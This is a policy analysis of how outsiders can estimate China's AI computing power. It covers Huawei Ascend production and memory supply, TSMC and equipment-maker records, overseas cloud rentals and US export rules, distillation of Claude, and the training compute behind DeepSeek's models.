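- Huawei received about 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. These contain 6.1 million stacks, but packaging losses mean that Huawei used about 7.6 million.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026, after the same losses.

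The middle step is the weakest because it relies on an estimate of how many chips Huawei had already made. If Huawei made fewer in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, it had more memory left for 2026. The errors for the two years partly cancel, so their combined output is more certain than either year's.

Smuggled memory is much harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, got HBM into China by attaching it to processors that didn't work. Both companies publish their revenue every month, and analysts noticed sharp increases. Epoch AI converts the revenue above the usual level into an amount of smuggled memory by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and treats the result as a scenario because it is so speculative. Patel and colleagues say the revenue later returned to normal. The smuggling may have stopped or moved to companies that don't publish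 monthly figures.

Grunewald estimates a much larger memory supply than Patel and colleagues do, about 7 million usable stacks. That would be enough for about 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses, so memory would not limit output in the example. The two estimates may not cover the same things, since Patel and colleagues' 2 million stacks include only new production by CXMT, not old stock or smuggled memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 falls between them and implies about 4.7 million stacks in finished chips.

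### How many Ascends?

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says the US government had assessed that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China that year. It also cites higher figures, including press reports of about 250,000 910Cs and an outside estimate of 800,000.

Patel and colleagues had counted 805,000 Ascends for 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark." In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated 800,000. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI takes much of its data on memory production from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. Physical evidence gives the higher figures stronger support. Analysts who took apart the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so Huawei could have assembled far more chips than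 Chinese factories could supply with parts.

The official figure may have been more accurate than it looks if it covered only chips with Chinese-made processors. But as an estimate of how much computing power China was gaining from Huawei, it would have been off by a factor of about four.

For 2026, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips than in 2025 unless it got more foreign memory, and perhaps only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's estimate a year later was 1.5 million:

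| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950PR accounts for half of the total. It seems to use something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory with less bandwidth. Huawei designed the chip for processing a user's prompt, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answer. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models. They were right that HBM was scarce, but they didn't expect Huawei to design a chip around the shortage.

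The 750,000 figure comes from a Tom's Hardware report about Huawei's plans, not from a count of memory. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weaker support than it seems because both numbers may come from the same company plan.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e because each is far more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's total is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

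That conclusion holds even with large errors in the inputs. For example, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast HBM capacity only at the end of each year, and that a finished chip appears five months after work on its memory begins. Together these assumptions cut the number of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million to the 240,000 in the table. Without them, Huawei's total would still be only about 5% of Nvidia's.

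Huawei's share looks much more important within China, since most of Nvidia's chips go elsewhere. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will add about as much computing power in 2026 as ChinaTalk counted in all the domestic chips made before then. But users may get less out of it than the H100e figure implies, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

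### Processors from Taiwan

American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Yet in 2024, according to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through orders placed by Sophgo, a Chinese company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company, but Sophgo has designed chips of its own and denied any business relationship with Huawei.

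The scheme came to light in October 2024, after TSMC had made the dies, when the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found one of them. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies require at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC had the design files for every wafer, but its records listed Sophgo as the customer. TechInsights had no access to TSMC's orders, but it could make the connection TSMC had missed because it found the die in a product with Huawei's name on it.

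Analysts can do a teardown without help from anyone in the supply chain, and the maker can't easily disguise the silicon. But someone has to get hold of the chip first, which usually means waiting until it is on the market. A few samples also can't show how many chips contain foreign parts.

Huawei's stock of dies from TSMC makes it hard to judge Chinese factories by its sales. Patel and colleagues count about 1.3 million Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025, which would need between 2 million and 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the TSMC dies were lost in packaging, the rest could have supplied all of these chips. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, but the sales figures can't show how many. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by mid-2026. Once it does, the number of new Ascends will be a better guide to what SMIC can make.

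### Turning foundries into reporters

About three months after the teardown, BIS issued its foundry rule, which presumes that advanced processors are controlled chips. Before the rule, a foundry could largely accept a customer's account of what a chip was for, unless it had reason to suspect the customer.

A foundry can now overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the chip's designer. It can also do so if it packages the chip itself in an acceptable location, or if an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Someone other than the customer therefore has to support the customer's account. The quarterly reports on designers with provisional approval also give BIS some of the information that only TSMC had in the Sophgo case.

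The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. It is less useful for learning about Huawei, because companies that expect a refusal have little reason to apply. Many Chinese firms, including phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo, remain lawful TSMC customers, so TSMC's records still cover a good deal of Chinese chip design.

Patel and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that Huawei has continued to use shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including networking switches and a data center processor called the Kunpeng 930. If they are right, Huawei is getting around foundry checks with chips that do not look like AI processors, and each chip TSMC makes for it leaves SMIC more capacity to make Ascends.

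SMIC is outside this reporting system. It is a Chinese company on the Entity List, and BIS has no practical way to make it disclose its customers.

### What the machine makers know

SMIC still has to buy machines, and its suppliers answer to the US, Dutch and Japanese governments. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from the five leading makers of chipmaking machines, which supply 80% to 85% of the world market. They are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2024, Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them, which was 39% of the five companies' revenue and 66% more than in 2022.

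The sales lists of all five companies show the same five restricted Chinese chipmakers among their top 30 customers in China between 2022 and 2024. One was SMIC. Three others, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, appear to belong to a hidden network of factories that work for Huawei, according to an October 2024 letter from the committee's leaders to the Commerce Department. The United States restricted those three that December. One supplier may see only an order from an unfamiliar company, but the five lists together can show that someone is equipping an entire factory, long before the factory sells a chip.

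The committee assumed that the companies' figures were accurate and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. It published its findings in October 2025, so even the 2024 data were about a year old. It recommended a faster system, in which suppliers would notify BIS of exports and use technology to track the machines. Tracking would address the risk that a Chinese company legally buys a machine for a factory that makes simple chips and then moves it to one that makes advanced chips.

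After a sale, the supplier's engineers install the machine, so they know which building it is in and when the factory could start using it. The factories also rely on the suppliers for maintenance. An engineer who repairs a machine is likely to see how heavily the factory uses it, and orders for parts that wear out with use give a rough idea of output over time. Suppliers can therefore learn something about how many wafers pass through a machine, but much less about how many of the chips work.

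American companies have lost much of this access. Their engineers need a BIS license to support restricted factories that make advanced chips, even to repair machines already installed. This makes the factories harder to run, but it also keeps Applied Materials, KLA and Lam out of the factories that matter most for estimating Ascend output. Dutch and Japanese restrictions are looser, so ASML and Tokyo Electron may now be able to see more of what happens inside.

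According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, a news summary, a Dutch book published in November 2025 claims that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears in China" and to provide information about its Chinese customers. ASML allegedly made the offer after it sold more machines to China than an informal agreement allowed.

ASML rejected this account in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), calling any reference to such an offer "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading." It said it had told the book's writers so before publication. The claim remains disputed. ASML does have the kind of information the book describes, and it has a strong commercial reason not to be seen passing it on, because Chinese customers might stop letting its engineers in.

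### The search for a missing EUV machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML he was worried that one of its EUV machines had reached China. The company had to account for every one it had ever made. It should be well placed to do so, since it is the only manufacturer, has built few of them and services them constantly. Each is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri for Reuters.

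ASML circulated a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. According to TechSpot, ASML said in the document that it could automatically detect a machine that behaved abnormally or lost its connection, and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

This is convincing for the 314 machines in use. A thief would have to take one apart and ship it without ASML noticing that it had gone offline, then run it without ASML's parts or engineers. The 26 decommissioned machines are harder to account for because they are switched off and send no signal, so locating them depends on ASML's records of where they went.

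Components are a bigger gap in the evidence. ASML says it has never shipped China any part "specially designed" for an EUV machine, but that wording leaves out parts with other uses, and ASML can't speak for everything its suppliers sell. American officials told Bloomberg, without providing documents, that ASML had sent China special transport equipment and other components for EUV systems. ASML denied it. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some believed related parts could have arrived through suppliers or other third parties. People who had heard the American case described it as "unverified" yet "not unfounded."

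China could also be working on EUV technology without any of ASML's machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, though it had not yet made a working chip. Evidence of EUV activity in China would therefore not show that ASML had lost track of any of its machines.

Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament on July 10 that there were no grounds for enforcement at that point, and he would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). DutchNews reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) that American officials had raised similar suspicions before without producing proof.

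EUV is the easy case, because China is not supposed to have any EUV machines. But SMIC makes Ascend processors with DUV machines, and ASML has sold hundreds of those to Chinese factories. It is useful to know which factory has each DUV machine and what it is used to make, and ASML learns much of this through routine service. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict ASML's repairs, spare parts and software support for DUV machines already in China, which would reduce its contact with those factories.

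## What can cloud and model providers see of a foreign customer's training?

A Chinese developer can train a model without owning chips by using chips in another country over a network, which is called remote access. At about 1.0 million H100e, this is the largest single source of Chinese AI computing in ChinaTalk's count. The company that runs the rented machines sees much more of the work than a chip seller does. How much of that Washington can learn depends on who the company is and where its machines are.

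### Three ways to use chips abroad

A Chinese firm can rent from an American cloud company or from a provider in a third country such as Malaysia or Japan. It can also have a foreign subsidiary buy chips and run its own data center. The same records exist in each case, but different companies hold them.

| Record | Renting from an American company | Renting from a third-country provider | Running a data center through a subsidiary |
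|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and contract | The American company, which may know only a reseller | The provider, which may know only a local subsidiary or reseller | The Chinese group, which is its own customer |
| Number of chips | The American company | The provider and its server supplier | The Chinese group and its server supplier |
| Hours used | The American company | The provider | The Chinese group |
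| Power | The American company and its utility | The provider and its utility | The Chinese group, its utility and any landlord |
| Network traffic | The American company | The provider | The Chinese group; its carrier sees the volume |
| Governments that can demand records | The United States, and the host country if the site is abroad | The host country; Washington has leverage through chip supplies | The host country, and China through the parent; Washington can reach the chip's seller |

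Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese firms probably rent computing power inside the United States but prefer third countries, because Washington can collect more intelligence at home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government get information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American courts order those providers to hand over data they store in other countries.

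These powers matter for ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, where its partner is the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk calls that cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of remote access. Outsiders have to guess how many chips it has, but Oracle should know the exact number, and the US government could probably get it through legal process. The US government has less power over ByteDance's other suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider. That would be about 90,000 H100e.

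The best-documented third-country case involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Nvidia had supplied Aivres, an American server maker, which sold the servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat rented them to INF Tech, and such rentals were legal at the time. Nvidia's sales records would list Aivres, but only Indosat had a contract with INF Tech.

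A provider's network records can miss training data that a customer carries in by hand. In March 2025, according to the Journal, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center, where they planned to build a model to take home. Monitoring for large uploads from China would not have detected the transfer. The provider still knew that someone had rented about 300 servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at eight per server.

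When a Chinese group runs its own data center abroad, no independent company measures its use of the chips. A landlord or utility can see how much power the site uses, and the server supplier has the original order, but only the group knows how many hours the chips run and for what workloads.

### What the bill reveals

Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers compute, partly to protect their privacy, although Tan notes that they technically could. Providers can still learn a lot from their billing records without reading customer data. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that providers can also limit how much computing each customer uses.

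The amount of computing is the number of chips × the time they ran × the top speed of each chip × utilization, the share of that top speed the work achieves. Suppose INF Tech ran all its chips for 90 days on one job.

| Quantity | Value | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,300 | Contract |
| Time | 7.8 million seconds | Billing system |
| Speed of each chip | 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second | Nvidia's specifications |
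| Utilization | 40% | An estimate |
| Total | 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations | The four values multiplied together |

The speed is for 16-bit operations because developers do much of their training at that precision. The provider knows the first three values almost exactly. Utilization of 30% would give 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and 50% would give 2.2 × 10²⁵, so the uncertainty is less than a factor of two. The middle of that range is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Tan writes that the cluster was orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model, but that is true only of much more recent models.

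Training also leaves a different pattern from serving, which means running a finished model to answer users.

| Signal | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on one job | Often thousands, working in step | Usually a much smaller group for each copy of the model |
| Activity | Steady for days or weeks | Rises and falls with users' demand |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy and regular | Usually lighter |
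| Traffic with the outside world | Large transfers of data, then little | A constant stream of requests and answers |
| Storage | Repeated saves of the whole model | Few large saves |

Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described the power pattern in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse and colleagues, 2025). In each training step, all the chips calculate and then exchange results, which takes less power than calculating. With tens of thousands of chips, the whole site's demand swings and can threaten the electricity grid. The paper proposes smoothing the swings with software, chip features and batteries. That would hide the pattern from anyone reading the building's electricity meter, though an operator with data from each server would lose less information.

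The usage patterns of training and serving are also becoming less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, and much of that work looks like serving users. A company that serves millions of users can also train during its quiet hours. Customers who want to hide their training can split a job among several providers, rent through shell companies or run useless calculations to disguise the pattern.

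A test that is right most of the time could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are training large models, and its test classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 95 of the trainers and 495 other customers, so only about one flag in six would be right. Screening by size first would help a great deal, since few customers rent thousands of chips.

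Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing supplied to each customer as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. They give a low rating to the cheaper method of comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Measuring these methods' error rates on a commercial cloud, with customers who were trying to evade detection, would give much stronger evidence than these ratings.

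### A range from 670,000 to 9 million

Each provider can count the chips its own Chinese customers use, but nobody outside the providers has the total. King (2026) tried to set limits on it in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Her upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and also removing the computing that cloud companies supply to leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million. After sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other", she puts the computing available for rent at about 9 million H100e.

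King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e is based on rentals that journalists have reported. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if those reports are accurate. The upper bound would require Chinese companies to rent every available chip, so it is not a plausible estimate.

The lower bound is sensitive to single contracts. Tan reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) from a Japanese provider. Finding one more deal of that size and one the size of ByteDance's Aolani plan would raise the lower bound by almost a fifth.

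Rented computing is harder to count than smuggled chips in one way, because a rental involves no suspicious shipment. Even the owners of the chips don't always know who the final user is. For example, Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some computing from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and then rents it to its own customers. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of neoclouds the least understood part of the problem, and its analyst had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for access.

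ChinaTalk also suggests, unconvincingly, that network delay probably prevents Chinese firms from using these chips for large training runs. Chips that train a model together need to exchange results quickly with each other, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometers away. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

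### Who has to report what

American export law hardly restricted these rentals for most of the time Chinese companies were building them up. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center outside China could therefore let a Chinese company use a restricted chip without the license needed to export that chip to China.

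In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. This would have given the US government something close to a direct record of foreign training on American clouds. The department has not put the proposal into effect, although both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed identity checks for cloud customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

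Congress has considered giving BIS broader powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The act would cover data centers in the United States as well as abroad. The House had passed it by November 2026, but it had not become law. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports would come mainly from companies that already check their customers.

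Chinese subsidiaries that buy their own chips fall under a different rule. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether this requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did.

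A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023." *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that BIS had in effect opened a loophole for a year, and says nobody knows exactly how many chips went through it. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that hundreds of thousands did.

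Whichever reading of the law is right, sellers who thought they needed no license had no reason to apply, so BIS may have no license files for those sales. It can still ask American exporters for their invoices, because the export rules require them to keep records for five years. The guidance also lets data centers that received unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). That would have been a good opportunity to make the data centers declare which chips they had.

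The November 2026 rule is the first to deal directly with overseas rentals. It limits unlicensed computing for Chinese customers to about 760 H100e, and INF Tech's cluster would be more than seven times that limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centers that already serve such customers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Operators must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

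By March 2027, BIS could therefore have its first official list of large overseas clusters with Chinese users. The list will be incomplete, because an operator that expects to be refused a license may drop its Chinese customers or hide them, and a customer could rent 700 H100e from each of several unconnected providers without any of them needing a license. But the rule does cover later changes in how an operator uses its chips, as Morrison Foerster notes.

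The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows. The exemption matters for ByteDance, whose main business depends on these systems. Developers often train them on the same chips as language models, so a provider may not be able to tell the two apart from billing and power data. To enforce the exemption, the provider may have to look more closely at the customer's work or trust the customer's description of it.

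Washington will also get monthly reports on the American-owned buyers that the rule exempts in Malaysia and the four other countries with a diversion risk, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent in America instead. The US government might then see more of their work. But Chinese firms know this, so some would probably turn to domestic or smuggled chips.

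### The objections of the cloud companies

Privacy is the most serious objection. Cloud customers include hospitals, banks and rival AI developers, who pay for assurance that the provider won't look at their work. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how providers back their contracts with encryption and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. Even with these protections, the provider can still count the chips and hours a customer uses.

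The article also raises a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the US government, and a court might treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company monitors customer data without a purpose of its own. This argument is stronger against reading customers' files than against using billing records, which companies keep for their own reasons. Foreign companies abroad generally have little constitutional protection, but a provider has to know which customers are foreign before it can treat them differently, so identity checks have to cover Americans to some extent.

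Tan expects providers to do most of the work of checking users, since BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. The cost of these checks is a weaker objection for the biggest firms than for small ones. A company that negotiates a contract for 15,000 chips can afford to find out who owns its customer. A neocloud that rents out single servers by the hour would find this harder, but few of its customers could train a large model.

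Providers would also lose business. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing under five- to seven-year contracts. Foreign operators might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks. Chinese chipmakers currently have few to spare for export, so the risk is greater in the long run.

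### What the questions give away

Companies that sell access to AI models can see the content of customers' requests, which cloud companies usually can't. Those requests are evidence about training when a rival developer uses the models for distillation, which means training its own model on their answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

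| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the accounts sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Writing code and using software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |

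The requests showed what the developers were trying to teach their models. DeepSeek's grading tasks suggest that it was using Claude's scores for reinforcement learning. The MiniMax case revealed the most, because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anyone with access to these logs could see that a training project was under way, which skills it was aiming for and how quickly the team could change its plans.

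A provider can learn little about the size of the project from the logs. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), MiniMax would have collected about 26 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, almost 600 times as many. MiniMax therefore probably wanted the answers for the later stages of training, when developers use much less data to teach particular skills. The requests also don't show how many chips the developer has or where they are.

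OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions, including by sending requests through third parties that hid their origin.

Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. Its account of MiniMax has some outside support, because the timing it describes matched MiniMax's public product plans.

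When a model provider closes the accounts used to copy its model, it stops the copying but can no longer watch what the customer does. Anthropic could see MiniMax change course within a day only because some of MiniMax's accounts were still open. If the provider publishes a report, the next group also learns which mistakes to avoid.

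## Can knowledge of chips be turned into knowledge of training runs?

A government that knew exactly how many AI chips a rival had would still not know what the rival was training. It would also need to know how long the chips ran and how much of their speed the work achieved, and usually only the operator has those figures. The calculation that a cloud provider can make for a customer such as INF Tech applies to any training run:

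training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Sales records help outsiders estimate the number of chips, and manufacturers publish peak speeds. DeepSeek is the best test of how well outsiders can estimate the other quantities needed to calculate training compute, because it disclosed nearly everything about one training run and almost nothing about a later one.

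### A run with the numbers disclosed

DeepSeek disclosed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days.

The size of the model gives a second way to work out the compute. Pre-training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Dividing that by the number of operations the chips could have done during the run gives the utilization.

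| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 |
| Peak speed of each chip | 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second |
| Time | 4.7 million seconds |
| Operations at peak speed | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations the model needed | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilization | 35% |

DeepSeek did much of this arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit speed, utilization was about 17%. The H100e is an 8-bit unit, so an analyst who multiplied a stock in H100e by the 8-bit speed and by 35% would overstate the training compute by a factor of two.

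*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for the computing that training requires to a model of V3's size. It predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported for the full training. This makes the disclosed run plausible, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported its hours honestly. The reported hours also exclude earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model. If that held for V3, the whole project would have taken 2,048 chips more than nine months.

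### One cluster, three histories

Suppose an outside government knows that a country has a cluster of 100,000 H100s. In 90 days at V3's utilization, the cluster could perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

| What the owner does with the cluster | Training runs | Operations in each |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one model on all the chips | 1 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Rents 2,000 chips each to 50 developers | 50 | 5.4 × 10²⁴ |
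| Serves finished models to users | 0 | none |

Each of the 50 smaller runs would still be larger than the run that trained V3, and many real runs are much smaller than V3's. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model trained on 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs in about 28 days. The 600,000 910Bs in ChinaTalk's count could complete roughly 60,000 runs like that in a year.

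Analysts have also tried to work backwards from a published model to the cluster that trained it. In April 2025 the Washington think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) argued that Tencent had probably broken a US rule against using American chips in Chinese supercomputers. IFP calculated that a cluster of more than about 2,700 H20s would break the rule, and that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model would have taken at least four months to train on a smaller one. Its conclusion that Tencent used a larger cluster was reasonable, but Tencent had not published the training time or confirmed that it used H20s, so a longer run on a smaller cluster remained possible.

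### Which chips trained DeepSeek's models?

For V3, the sources mostly agree. IFP concluded that DeepSeek had trained V3 and its reasoning model R1 largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), repeats the figure of 2,048 H800s but adds no independent support because it comes from the same company.

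V4 is much harder to trace. On February 24, 2026, two months before V4's release, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior Trump administration official alleging that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government got this information. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that the official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips and claim publicly that it had used Huawei's.

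DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the model's size and training data but not the type of training chip, the number of chips or the hours. V4-Pro, the larger version, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula used for V3, pre-training needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as V3. DeepSeek tested one piece of its software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but it describes much of its low-level code in Nvidia's terms. For example, it checked some of that code bit for bit against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and it designed part of its training code around the processing units inside an Nvidia chip. This suggests that DeepSeek did at least some of the training on Nvidia chips.

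The leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting adds another candidate. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. The arithmetic allows all of the following:

| Hypothetical cluster | Utilization | Days to pre-train V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 35% | 158 |
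| 2,000 Blackwell B200s | 35% | 71 |
| 16,000 Ascend 910Cs, tuned software | 34% | 27 |
| 16,000 Ascend 910Cs, untuned software | 12% | 80 |

The two Ascend utilization rates are measurements. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how engineers further trained V4-Pro on 910Cs and raised utilization from 11.67% to 34.22% by changing the software. This made the same chips almost three times as productive, which suppliers' records could not have shown.

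Chip counts therefore can't establish which hardware DeepSeek used for V4. The Blackwell allegation is plausible, since smugglers have brought many of these chips into China, but the only public evidence for Blackwells in particular is still one official's word. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire found it notable that DeepSeek named its chips for V3 but not for V4. The omission is consistent with the allegation, but DeepSeek could also have left out the chips because it trained on several kinds, or because it had learned how much attention such details attract in Washington.

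The official's forecast of a Huawei claim was partly right. DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had been used for some of the training, according to Cunningham. But "training" also covers post-training, the later stages that teach a model particular skills, and nobody specified which stage used Huawei's chips.

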